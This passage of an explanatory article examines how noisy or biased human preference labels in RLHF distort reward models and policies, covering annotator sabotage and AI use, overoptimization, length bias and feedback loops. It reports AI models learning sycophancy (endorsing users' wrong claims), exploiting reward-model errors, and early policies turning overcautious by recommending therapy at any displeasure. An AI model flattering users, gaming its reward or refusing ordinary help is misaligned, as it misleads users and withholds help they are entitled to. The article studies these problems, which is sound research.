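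A few people produce bad labels on purpose. One contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Picking the worst answer does more damage per label, because nearly all of a competent saboteur's labels are wrong, while about half of random labels are still right. But the saboteur is easier to catch, because someone who fails almost every gold question stands out more than someone who fails half of them.

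### Answers that are hard to tell apart, or hard to check

Labels can also get worse while the annotators stay the same, because the answers they compare change. Training tends to make a policy's answers more alike, and even OpenAI's researchers agreed only 65% of the time when comparing two answers from the same policy. Meta's annotators likewise marked more comparisons "unsure" as Llama 2 improved.

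Low agreement on such pairs is sometimes harmless. If two summaries are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the annotator picks, and a roughly even split of votes correctly gives them similar reward scores. Low agreement is more worrying when one answer is much better for a reason annotators can't see. For example, two answers to a tax law question may both be long and fluent, but one relies on a rule that has since changed. Annotators who don't know about the change may split evenly, or they may agree on the wrong answer because it is better organized. The agreement rate can't distinguish these harmful labels from the harmless ones on nearly equal answers.

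The usual remedy is to hire experts, but they are finding the work harder too. In Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* (2025), an article in The Information, one expert describes looking for linguistics tasks that OpenAI's models would fail. The expert found three or four a week with o3, but one or two with GPT-5, which was released in the summer of 2025. The strongest models have improved a great deal since then.

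Writing a question that a model gets wrong is a different task from comparing two of its answers, and usually a harder one. But the expert could work in a familiar field and spend days on a single problem, while an annotator has to judge whatever comes up in the minutes available. If specialists need several days to find one failure when they are looking for it, generalists will probably miss some of the failures in ordinary answers.

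None of these accounts measured how often annotators miss such errors, but they do suggest that people increasingly cannot tell whether a long technical answer is correct by reading it. People can still reliably report which explanation they found clearer, because their own reaction is the evidence.

### Annotators who hand the judging to AI

An annotator who is short of time and unsure which answer is better can simply paste both into a chatbot. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

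Cox gives no rate, and some people on these projects write prompts or critiques instead of comparing answers. The clearest evidence that contractors use AI for the judging itself comes from Mercor. Tangermann reports that a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate the output of AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

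Similar problems arose earlier at Scale AI, the company that had supplied OpenAI's annotators in 2019. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an Inc. magazine investigation of Scale's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to internal documents, a program meant for qualified experts filled up with spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients required. Scale disputed the story and said it had removed spam before anything reached customers. If so, the documents show how bad the submitted work was but not the quality of the data Google received.

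Researchers have measured AI use more carefully on public crowdsourcing platforms. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

More recent rates of language model use vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They judged from copying, pasting and other behavior that under 10% of participants on Prolific had used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm individual cases. Every participant had an approval rating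 above 98% from previous work, so a good record offered little protection against this.

Asking people on Prolific not to use AI brought the number who did down to zero, but so few had used it to begin with that this could have been chance. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the answers, apparently because some workers gave worse answers without the chatbot than with it.

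Researchers who use crowdsourcing often don't know whether they are receiving AI-generated responses. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

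All these figures are for writing tasks, so they can't be used to estimate the rate among people who compare answers. Investigators also have less evidence to work with in preference labeling. The usual clues are a recognizable style and suspiciously fast work, but a vote for answer A has no style, and a slow vote may only mean that the annotator was waiting for the chatbot to reply.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, make the same point about multiple-choice labeling in general and propose comparing workers' answers instead. The team first has a language model label some of the items, then checks whether two workers' answers are still related after accounting for the model's labels. Two people who both read the items should sometimes notice the same thing that the model missed. If their answers have nothing in common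 beyond what the model's labels predict, they have probably added no judgment of their own.

AI judgments are not necessarily worse than those of a hurried person, and many developers now buy AI labels openly. Concealed AI use causes a separate problem, because the developer believes it has many independent opinions when some come from the same model. Suppose annotators are each right 83% of the time and agree on 72% of pairs. If 30% of them begin copying one chatbot that is also right 83% of the time, average accuracy stays the same, but agreement rises to about 74.5%. The copied labels all contain the same errors, so a majority vote will correct fewer errors than before.

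### Growth without decline

Stiennon and colleagues warned in 2020 that annotators' criteria might also shift gradually as new people joined and experienced ones did more of the work. To detect this drift, in most batches they included anchor comparisons between summaries from their supervised baseline and the human-written ones. Neither source changed during the project, so a lasting change in how often annotators preferred one to the other would have suggested that the annotators had changed.

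Stiennon and colleagues found no disagreement between their annotators and the researchers beyond the normal noise. They had collected 64,832 comparisons, about as many labels as the largest runs of the 2019 experiment had used. The 2019 project struggled with its annotators, while Stiennon's team kept theirs close to the researchers' standard, so the number of labels cannot explain the difference. They also say that their quality procedures became more rigorous as the project went on.

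The anchor comparisons could have missed some kinds of drift. For example, annotators might have come to prefer a feature that appeared only in the newer policies' summaries, which would not have changed their choices between two older sources. The project was also small by current standards, and its researchers had time to hold office hours. Nobody appears to have published a comparable record, good or bad, for a workforce of thousands.

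## What do bad labels do to the reward model and the policy?

The damage from bad labels depends mostly on whether the errors cancel out. Random errors mostly do, given enough data, but more labels that share the same error only reinforce it in the reward model.

### Random errors shrink the score gap

Take the two rice answers again, and suppose 80% of annotators prefer the short correct one, answer A. Each annotator then records the opposite of their real choice with probability $e$, at random. A gets a vote either from someone who prefers it and records that correctly, or from someone who prefers B and slips:

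$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

With $P = 0.8$ and $e = 0.2$, A still wins with 68% of the votes, but its lead in reward score falls from 1.39 points to 0.75. The more popular answer wins on average whenever $e$ is below one half.

The smaller lead is also harder to detect. A was 30 percentage points above an even split and is now 18 points above it, so its lead is $1-2e = 0.6$ times what it was. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a team needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to be equally sure that A is ahead. This multiplier is 1.6 at a 10% error rate, 2.8 at the 20% rate in this example, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

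Bad labels shrink large reward gaps the most. With $e = 0.2$, no answer can get more than 80% of the votes, so no gap can exceed 1.39 points. An answer that 99% of annotators would reject as dangerous should trail by 4.6 points, but now trails by only 1.35. If the reference model was equally likely to write either answer and $\beta = 1$, the best policy would write the dangerous one 21% of the time instead of 1%. A developer can lower $\beta$ to compensate, but then the policy also follows the reward model's mistakes more closely.

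All this assumes that annotators make mistakes equally often in both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a more general formula with a separate error rate for each direction. Suppose annotators who would prefer the short answer, A, on a careful reading choose the long one 40% of the time because it looks thorough, while those who would prefer the long answer choose the short one only 10% of the time. A's share of the votes is then $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.50$, so it no longer leads, and 34% of the labels are wrong. If both groups had made mistakes 34% of the time, A would still have won about 60% of the votes.

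### What happens when researchers flip labels

Measuring the harm from label errors requires many labels and a known right answer for each. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model both to supply the labels in place of human annotators and to evaluate the results. Later researchers added errors by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs, a protocol that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as standard.

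Reward models tolerate label noise surprisingly well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels averaged 84.3% accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models score the better answer higher. Accuracy fell to 75.7% when half the training labels were arbitrary and to 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were. An arbitrary label is correct about half the time, so when half the labels were arbitrary, only about a quarter were wrong. This kind of test checks only the order of the scores, so it would miss smaller gaps between them.

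In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how label errors affect the policy in summarization and dialogue. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from a 770-million-parameter model and grouped them into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the pairs, with error rates from 5% to 50%. They then trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO and measured how often its answers beat the original model's.

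At error rates below 30%, each additional 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. The number of extra labels needed to offset random errors also rises slowly at first and then steeply, which would produce a curve of about this shape. Gao and colleagues collected estimates from earlier work that put the noise in real preference data at roughly 20–40%, so some datasets may be close to the steep part.

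They also concluded that the harm depends on the rate of errors, not their type. This seems to contradict the example above, but they compared only three kinds of random error: uniform flips, flips that are more likely when two answers have similar scores, and flips caused by adding random noise to each answer's score. None of these systematically favored a feature such as length, so they didn't test whether the finding also holds for shared errors.

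### When random errors don't average out

Averaging out labeling errors requires many labels that bear on the same question, and a small or varied dataset may have few. Teams usually buy only one label per pair, so the reward model has to average over similar pairs. If hardly any other pairs concern food safety, a single labeling mistake on the rice question has nothing to cancel it.

A large reward model can also memorize individual labels, especially if it sees them several times. Pan and colleagues split the expected training loss on an input $x$ into two parts:

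$$(1-\rho(x))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho(x)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(x)$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the chance that the label for $x$ is wrong, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss against the right label, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ is the loss against a wrong one. Training minimizes the total, so it pushes the model to fit both right and wrong labels.

Since $\rho$ depends on $x$, the average error rate can be misleading. Pan and colleagues argue that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise models the chance of a flip as depending on the content of the pair. Suppose annotators get 10% of labels wrong on easy prompts, which make up four-fifths of the data, and 60% wrong on the rest. The overall error rate is 20%, as before. But on the hard prompts, an answer that deserves 80% of the votes gets $0.6 - 0.2 \times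 0.8 = 44\%$, so the worse answer wins. Careless guessing can't produce an error rate above 50%, so something about those answers must be misleading most annotators in the same direction, as with the well-organized tax answer that relies on an outdated rule.

Under some conditions, more noisy data may even hurt. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found signs of this with reinforcement-learning agents that were not language models. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels in the situations used to train the reward model, but further from it in the situations that mattered for training the agent. A reward model can therefore look accurate on data like its own training set and still produce a bad policy.

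### Overoptimization

Training against an imperfect reward model often improves a policy for a while and then makes it worse, even though the reward score keeps rising. This is called overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports an example in which human judges found that a policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had improved after 79 steps but was much worse after 158. Its reward score rose throughout.

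The main cause is selection. A reward score combines an answer's true quality with error. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers mostly selects for quality, but picking the top scorer out of 10,000 also selects for whatever the reward model overrates most. This might only slow the improvement if the errors were equally large everywhere, but training also moves the policy toward answers unlike those the annotators compared, where the errors can be much larger.

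*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted this pattern with simple curves. For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score, the gain in true quality is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $b$ how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. Quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Worse labels would therefore bring the peak forward if they reduced $a$ by a larger proportion than $b$, or raised $b$.

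Label-flipping experiments suggest that this happens. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with language models prompted in 13 different ways, then flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the resulting labels. As they increased $n$, overoptimization appeared only at 25% and 35%.

Dubois and colleagues then asked human judges to compare the trained policies with an older OpenAI model. The policy trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time, about the same as before training (44%). A policy trained on labels from a single, highly consistent GPT-4 prompt won 50%. The label sources differed in more than their error rates, so the flips may not have caused all of this gap.

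In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with 25% of labels flipped. They trained five reward models on the same data and averaged their scores to select answers by best-of-$n$. Averaging prevented overoptimization with clean labels but not with noisy ones. The five models had all learned from the same wrong labels, so they probably shared some of the resulting errors, which averaging can't remove. With noisy labels and a single reward model, stopping overoptimization during PPO training required a KL penalty strong enough to noticeably reduce the final quality.

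The latest work links the turning point to the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors. The safe amount of divergence therefore grows very slowly with data: ten times as many labels add only about 2.3 units.

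If random flips act like a loss of labels, an error rate of 20% wastes nearly two-thirds of the labels, which would lower the safe divergence by roughly 1.0. An error rate of 40% would lower it by roughly 3.2. For comparison, choosing the best of 1,024 answers uses a divergence of 5.9. Aouad and colleagues did not test this calculation, but when they changed 33.6% of the labels with random noise, the best achievable quality still grew with the square root of $\log M$, although the fit was slightly looser. They suspect that noisy data needs more samples before the errors average out.

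*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found overoptimization even with error-free labels from the gold model, because a smaller reward model trained on limited data is still imperfect. Coste and colleagues' experiments could not reveal flaws in their gold model, which had itself learned from human preferences. If the people who gave those preferences overvalued length, the gold model would have counted length as quality, and a policy that wrote needlessly long answers would have appeared to improve.

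### How a small shared error becomes a habit

The human annotators in the AlpacaFarm study preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers containing lists 69% of the time. Some of this may be justified, but suppose the length preference is pure bias, so that 62% of annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers. The reward model would then score the longer answer 0.49 points higher.

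More labels make this bonus more precise. With 100 labels, the margin of error around the 62% is about 10 percentage points, so a team might not notice the bias. With 10,000, the margin is about one point, but the estimate settles at 62% rather than the 50% that equal quality would justify.

Training then amplifies the bonus. A bonus of $\delta$ points multiplies the odds of a long answer by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, according to the optimal-policy formula. The table shows how often the optimal policy would write the long answer if length were the only difference that affected the score.

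| KL penalty $\beta$ | Reference model writes long answers 10% of the time | Reference model writes long answers 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 99% |

As with the rice answers, a weak penalty lets a modest preference become nearly universal in the policy's output. Random labeling errors can't do this at any rate below one half, because they narrow the gap between two answers without reversing it.

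Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. Training makes a behavior more common exactly when, among the reference model's answers, the behavior is positively correlated with $\exp(r/\beta)$. When optimization is weak, the behavior becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. The effect is largest when the reference model's answers are split between showing the behavior and not showing it. If the model almost never agrees with a user's mistake, for example, training has little agreement to amplify.

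They traced the reward gap back to the annotators' choices by assuming unlimited data, which removes random error. The gap depends on the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one, so its direction can differ from the majority preference on most pairs. For example, if 60% of annotators favor agreement on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do on the tenth, where agreeing would be disastrous, the average log-odds is slightly negative. Weak optimization would then make the policy agree less often, but strong optimization can reverse this if a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores.

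Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made endorsement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

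### Do annotators really reward agreement?

The evidence that annotators favor sycophantic answers is mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

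Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer annotators preferred, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness. By the formula above, if annotators preferred matching answers 56% of the time, a policy that initially gave such answers half the time would give them 92% of the time after training with $\beta = 0.1$. But when Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against Anthropic's Claude 2 reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, possibly because the reward model also rewarded competing features.

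*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examines whether the agreement that annotators reward is inappropriate. It uses a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did 35.5% of the time and less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected preferences from annotators in five countries.

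Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly favored the less agreeable answer. A general taste for flattery would not produce such different results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the differences depend partly on who the annotators are and what they are asked to do.

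They also point out that accurate labels can lead a reward model to learn the wrong preference. If most users in a dataset are right, annotators will correctly choose answers that agree with them, and the reward model may learn that agreement itself is good. It would then favor agreeing with users who are wrong, even though no annotator made a mistake. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested how easily reward models pick up such a cue by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of a fixed share of training answers, such as 40%. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model was vulnerable to the cue, and was generally less accurate on ordinary examples than models designed to resist such cues.

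Annotators who share a bias may do so partly because of their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that conditions common to a group can push its members' judgments in the same direction. The short deadlines many annotators describe could plausibly have this effect.

### Biases in current reward models

Recent reward models still have these biases, but not always in the expected direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They used only questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

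One test of length compared a wrong answer to a school math problem with two correct ones, one averaging 171 words and the other 477. An older reward model was much more likely to pick the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were more likely to pick it when it was short, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five models also penalized doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. These tests can't show how much of each bias came from the labels, because a reward model also inherits tendencies from the language model it starts from.

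Correcting one bias can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a current reward model, with and without a penalty for each token. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. Long answers and confident answers had both earned reward, so when the penalty reduced the reward for length, training pushed the policy toward sounding confident.

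## How do the reward model's errors come back to the annotators?

Once a policy has learned to write long, confident answers, annotators see more of them in the next round of comparisons. Developers send these answers back on purpose, to correct the reward model's mistakes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports that the team's reward models became less reliable at high scores. The team attributed this to having too few comparisons between high-scoring answers. They therefore had annotators compare answers from their best current policies, added the new labels to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies roughly every week.

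Refitting the reward model on new labels corrects its errors when annotators can see that an overrated answer is bad, because they reject the answer and the refitted model lowers its score. If annotators share the reward model's mistake, their labels confirm it. Errors can return to annotators by four routes, only one of which requires the annotators to change.

### Training leaves the errors that annotators miss

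Suppose 10% of a policy's answers contain an obvious error and another 10% contain a hidden one, such as the outdated tax rule. Annotators choose a sound answer over an obviously wrong one 75% of the time, but over one with a hidden error only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Under the optimal-policy formula with $\beta = 0.5$, one round of training cuts the share of answers with obvious errors from 10% to 1.2%, while the share with hidden errors rises slightly to 11%.

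When only one answer in a pair has an error, annotators chose the error-free answer 62.5% of the time before training and 53% afterward. Their skill is the same, but the answers now contain fewer errors. Label accuracy can therefore drop because the model has improved.

Hidden errors are worse when they come with something annotators like. Annotators may prefer an answer that confidently states an outdated tax rule to one that correctly warns that the law has changed and tells the reader to check. The reward model then scores such answers higher, and training makes the error more common.

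Answers that the reward model overrates can keep coming back even when the feedback is accurate. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyzes a policy and a reward model that are retrained in turn. In its simulations, the feedback gives each answer's true quality, but the reward model may be too simple to represent it, so some answers can stay overrated after each retraining.

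Gauthier and colleagues split the ideal training signal for the policy into two parts. One raises the policy's score under the current reward model. The other accounts for how the policy's answers will change the reward model at its next refit, and discounts answers the reward model currently overrates. Standard RLHF uses only the first part, so the policy moves toward the overrated answers, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. In their small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality. Bad answers that return each round therefore aren't necessarily the annotators' fault.

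### The answers become harder to tell apart

Because training makes a policy's answers more alike, Bai and colleagues showed annotators answers from several versions of the policy at once. Their final reward model was still less accurate on the newer comparisons. It predicted 74% of annotators' choices between answers from the early models, 70% between answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% between answers from the policies trained on weekly feedback.

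The rise in "unsure" ratings at Meta fits this pattern. Over the 14 weekly batches described in *Llama 2*, the share of comparisons that annotators rated "significantly better" also fell. Meta attributes this to annotators increasingly having to choose between two equally good answers. That is plausible, but Meta was also adding annotators and collecting longer conversations, and either change could have made annotators less sure.

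Each label carries less information when the two answers are more evenly matched, just as it does when labels are noisier. If the share of annotators who prefer the more popular answer falls from 80% to 60%, a team needs about nine times as many labels to establish which kind of answer annotators prefer.

The larger problem is that the annotators' shared bias need not shrink as answers get closer in quality. Suppose one answer is 1.39 points better than another, but the worse one is longer and gets the 0.49-point length bonus calculated earlier from the AlpacaFarm annotators' choices. Annotators still pick the better answer 71% of the time. If training narrows the quality gap to 0.3 points while the answers still differ in length, the same bias means they pick the better one only 45% of the time.

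Some developers discard comparisons in which annotators only slightly preferred one answer. Meta collected new preference labels for Llama 3 in each of six rounds, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company trained only on comparisons in which annotators rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". This probably removes a lot of random error, but it doesn't remove comparisons in which annotators strongly preferred an answer for a bad reason.

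A team can't rely on the previous round's reward model to check the new labels either. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models that developers repeatedly improved during public use, tested reward models on batches collected after those reward models were trained. The reward models correctly predicted about 55–60% of annotators' choices on fixed conversations and 50–55% on live ones, which is close to guessing. So when the old reward model disagrees with a new label, the team has little evidence of which is wrong.

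### A flaw in both answers cancels out

Suppose both answers to the rice question fail to mention that cooked rice should be cooled quickly. A careful annotator may notice the omission, but still has to choose one of the two. If the omission costs each answer $c$ points, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((q_A - c) - (q_B - c)\big) = \sigma(q_A - q_B)$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the answers' quality apart from the omission. The cost $c$ drops out, so even a perfect annotator's label contains no trace of the objection. If 90% of a policy's answers share a flaw and a team pairs them at random, both answers have it in 81% of comparisons, and only 18% of comparisons pair a flawed answer with a sound one.

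Anthropic ran into a related limit with harmful requests. Annotators tried to provoke the models into harmful answers and, at each step, chose the more harmful of two. Some of the early policies became too cautious and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues would have preferred a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps talked the user out of it. But annotators continued each conversation from the worse answer, so the data never showed what a sophisticated reply would look like beyond the first turn. The annotators followed their instructions correctly, and the instructions themselves caused this gap. A reward model can't learn from comparisons to value a kind of answer that doesn't appear in them.

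### Do annotators' standards move?

In the fourth route, the annotators themselves change. They get used to what they see every day, or they adopt an AI's judgments as their own. The evidence for this comes from studies of other tasks.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's outputs as good or bad as it extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Grading changed the practitioners' criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria to better fit the model's behavior. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities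 be proper nouns.

Only some of this drift would worry an RLHF team, since adding a criterion for a newly discovered failure is an improvement. The loosened rule is closer to the worrying kind. An annotator who required every entity to be a proper noun would prefer a list containing only proper nouns to one containing mostly proper nouns. Under the looser rule the two lists tie, so the annotator chooses based on something else, such as length or layout. The annotator no longer penalizes the flaw, but doesn't reward it either.

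The study was small, and each session lasted about an hour. The practitioners graded one output at a time against criteria they could revise, whereas annotators compare two answers under written instructions. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among subject experts and lay users, but asks whether their criteria had really drifted or they were only responding to the outputs in front of them. Either would be enough to change the labels in the feedback loop. The difference matters for recovery because a response to particular outputs should fade once the outputs improve, while a real change in standards might not.

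*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people absorb an AI's bias. Fifty participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each shown for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers gave that response 65% of the time.

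A new group of 50 people then did the task, at first on their own, and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Next, they gave their own answer for each set, saw the network's answer, and could change theirs. Their *first* answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, became more biased over time, rising from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such change. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, the share of "more sad" answers still rose, but only to 55.3%.

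In RLHF, a weak KL penalty can turn a small bias into one that appears in nearly every response, much as Glickman and Sharot's network amplified a small bias in its training labels. When they trained the network on accurate labels with a three-point tilt toward "sad", its bias stayed at three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time, because the tilt was the only pattern left to learn.

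The human step is harder to transfer to annotation because participants saw an explicit verdict on every trial of a quick visual task with little else to go on, while annotators normally see two answers and no verdict. Annotators who secretly consult a chatbot are in a position closer to that of the participants. Another of the experiments tested exposure to outputs alone. One group saw images of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. This group picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the images and 38% afterward. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

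So brief exposure can shift people's choices, at least for a while. The researchers didn't establish how long the effect lasts, and they didn't retrain an AI on the changed judgments, so the study covered only one cycle of the feedback loop. Exposure can also improve people's judgment. In a task about moving dots, participants who saw an accurate algorithm's estimates became more accurate. If a policy's answers are mostly good, regular exposure to them might improve annotators' judgment too.

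The evidence on preference labels is weak, but it suggests that annotators' standards are stable. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that adding new labels barely reduced reward models' accuracy on earlier batches, and interprets this as a sign that labels from different periods were consistent. But the earlier labels were apparently still in the training data, so the reward models could have kept fitting them even if annotators' standards had changed.

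### A toy model

A small invented model shows how these pieces interact. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers come from a real project.

A flaw appears in 20% of a policy's answers. When annotators compare a flawed answer with a sound one (a mixed pair), 60% prefer the flawed one. The reward model learns this exactly and gives the flaw a bonus of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of the flaw by

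$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{0.41}{0.5}\Big) = \Big(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\Big)^{2} = 2.25$$

If each round starts from the previous round's policy and uses it as the reference, the odds of the flaw grow by this factor each round. The flaw appears in 36% of answers after one round, 56% after two, 74% after three and 86% after four.

The table compares this with three variations. In two of them, each round restarts from the original policy. In the columns marked "exposure", annotators prefer the flawed answer more often as flawed answers become more common, with probability $0.55 + 0.2x$, where $x$ is the current share of flawed answers.

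| After round | Continue, fixed 60% | Mixed pairs in that case | Continue, exposure | Restart, fixed 60% | Restart, exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 32% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 46% | 34% | 36% | 34% |
| 2 | 56% | 49% | 58% | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 74% | 38% | 84% | 36% | 42% |
| 4 | 86% | 23% | 97% | 36% | 43% |

The share of mixed pairs is $2x(1-x)$, which peaks when half the answers are flawed. After eight rounds in the first column, 99.4% of answers would have the flaw, and only about 12 comparisons in 1,000 would be mixed. If the team then retrained its annotators, only those 12 comparisons would show that the annotators now disliked the flaw.

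Tracking the share of bad labels would also be misleading. In the first column, labels that favor a flawed answer over a sound one rise from 19% of all comparisons to 30% after the second round, then fall to 14% after the fourth, even though annotators behave the same way throughout and the flaw keeps spreading.

Restarting removes the compounding, because each round begins at 20% and ends at 36%, however many rounds the team runs. Bai and colleagues trained a new model in each iteration. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared the options using simulated labels. They found restarting the most robust, while policies that continued from the last round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. But restarting also discards the good behavior the policy had learned, so the policy has to learn it again using the new reward model.

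### Accumulation and a decline that feeds itself

In the first column, the labels never get worse, but an error of constant size still accumulates because each round builds on the last. Four rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ give the same result as optimizing harder in a single round at $\beta = 0.125$.

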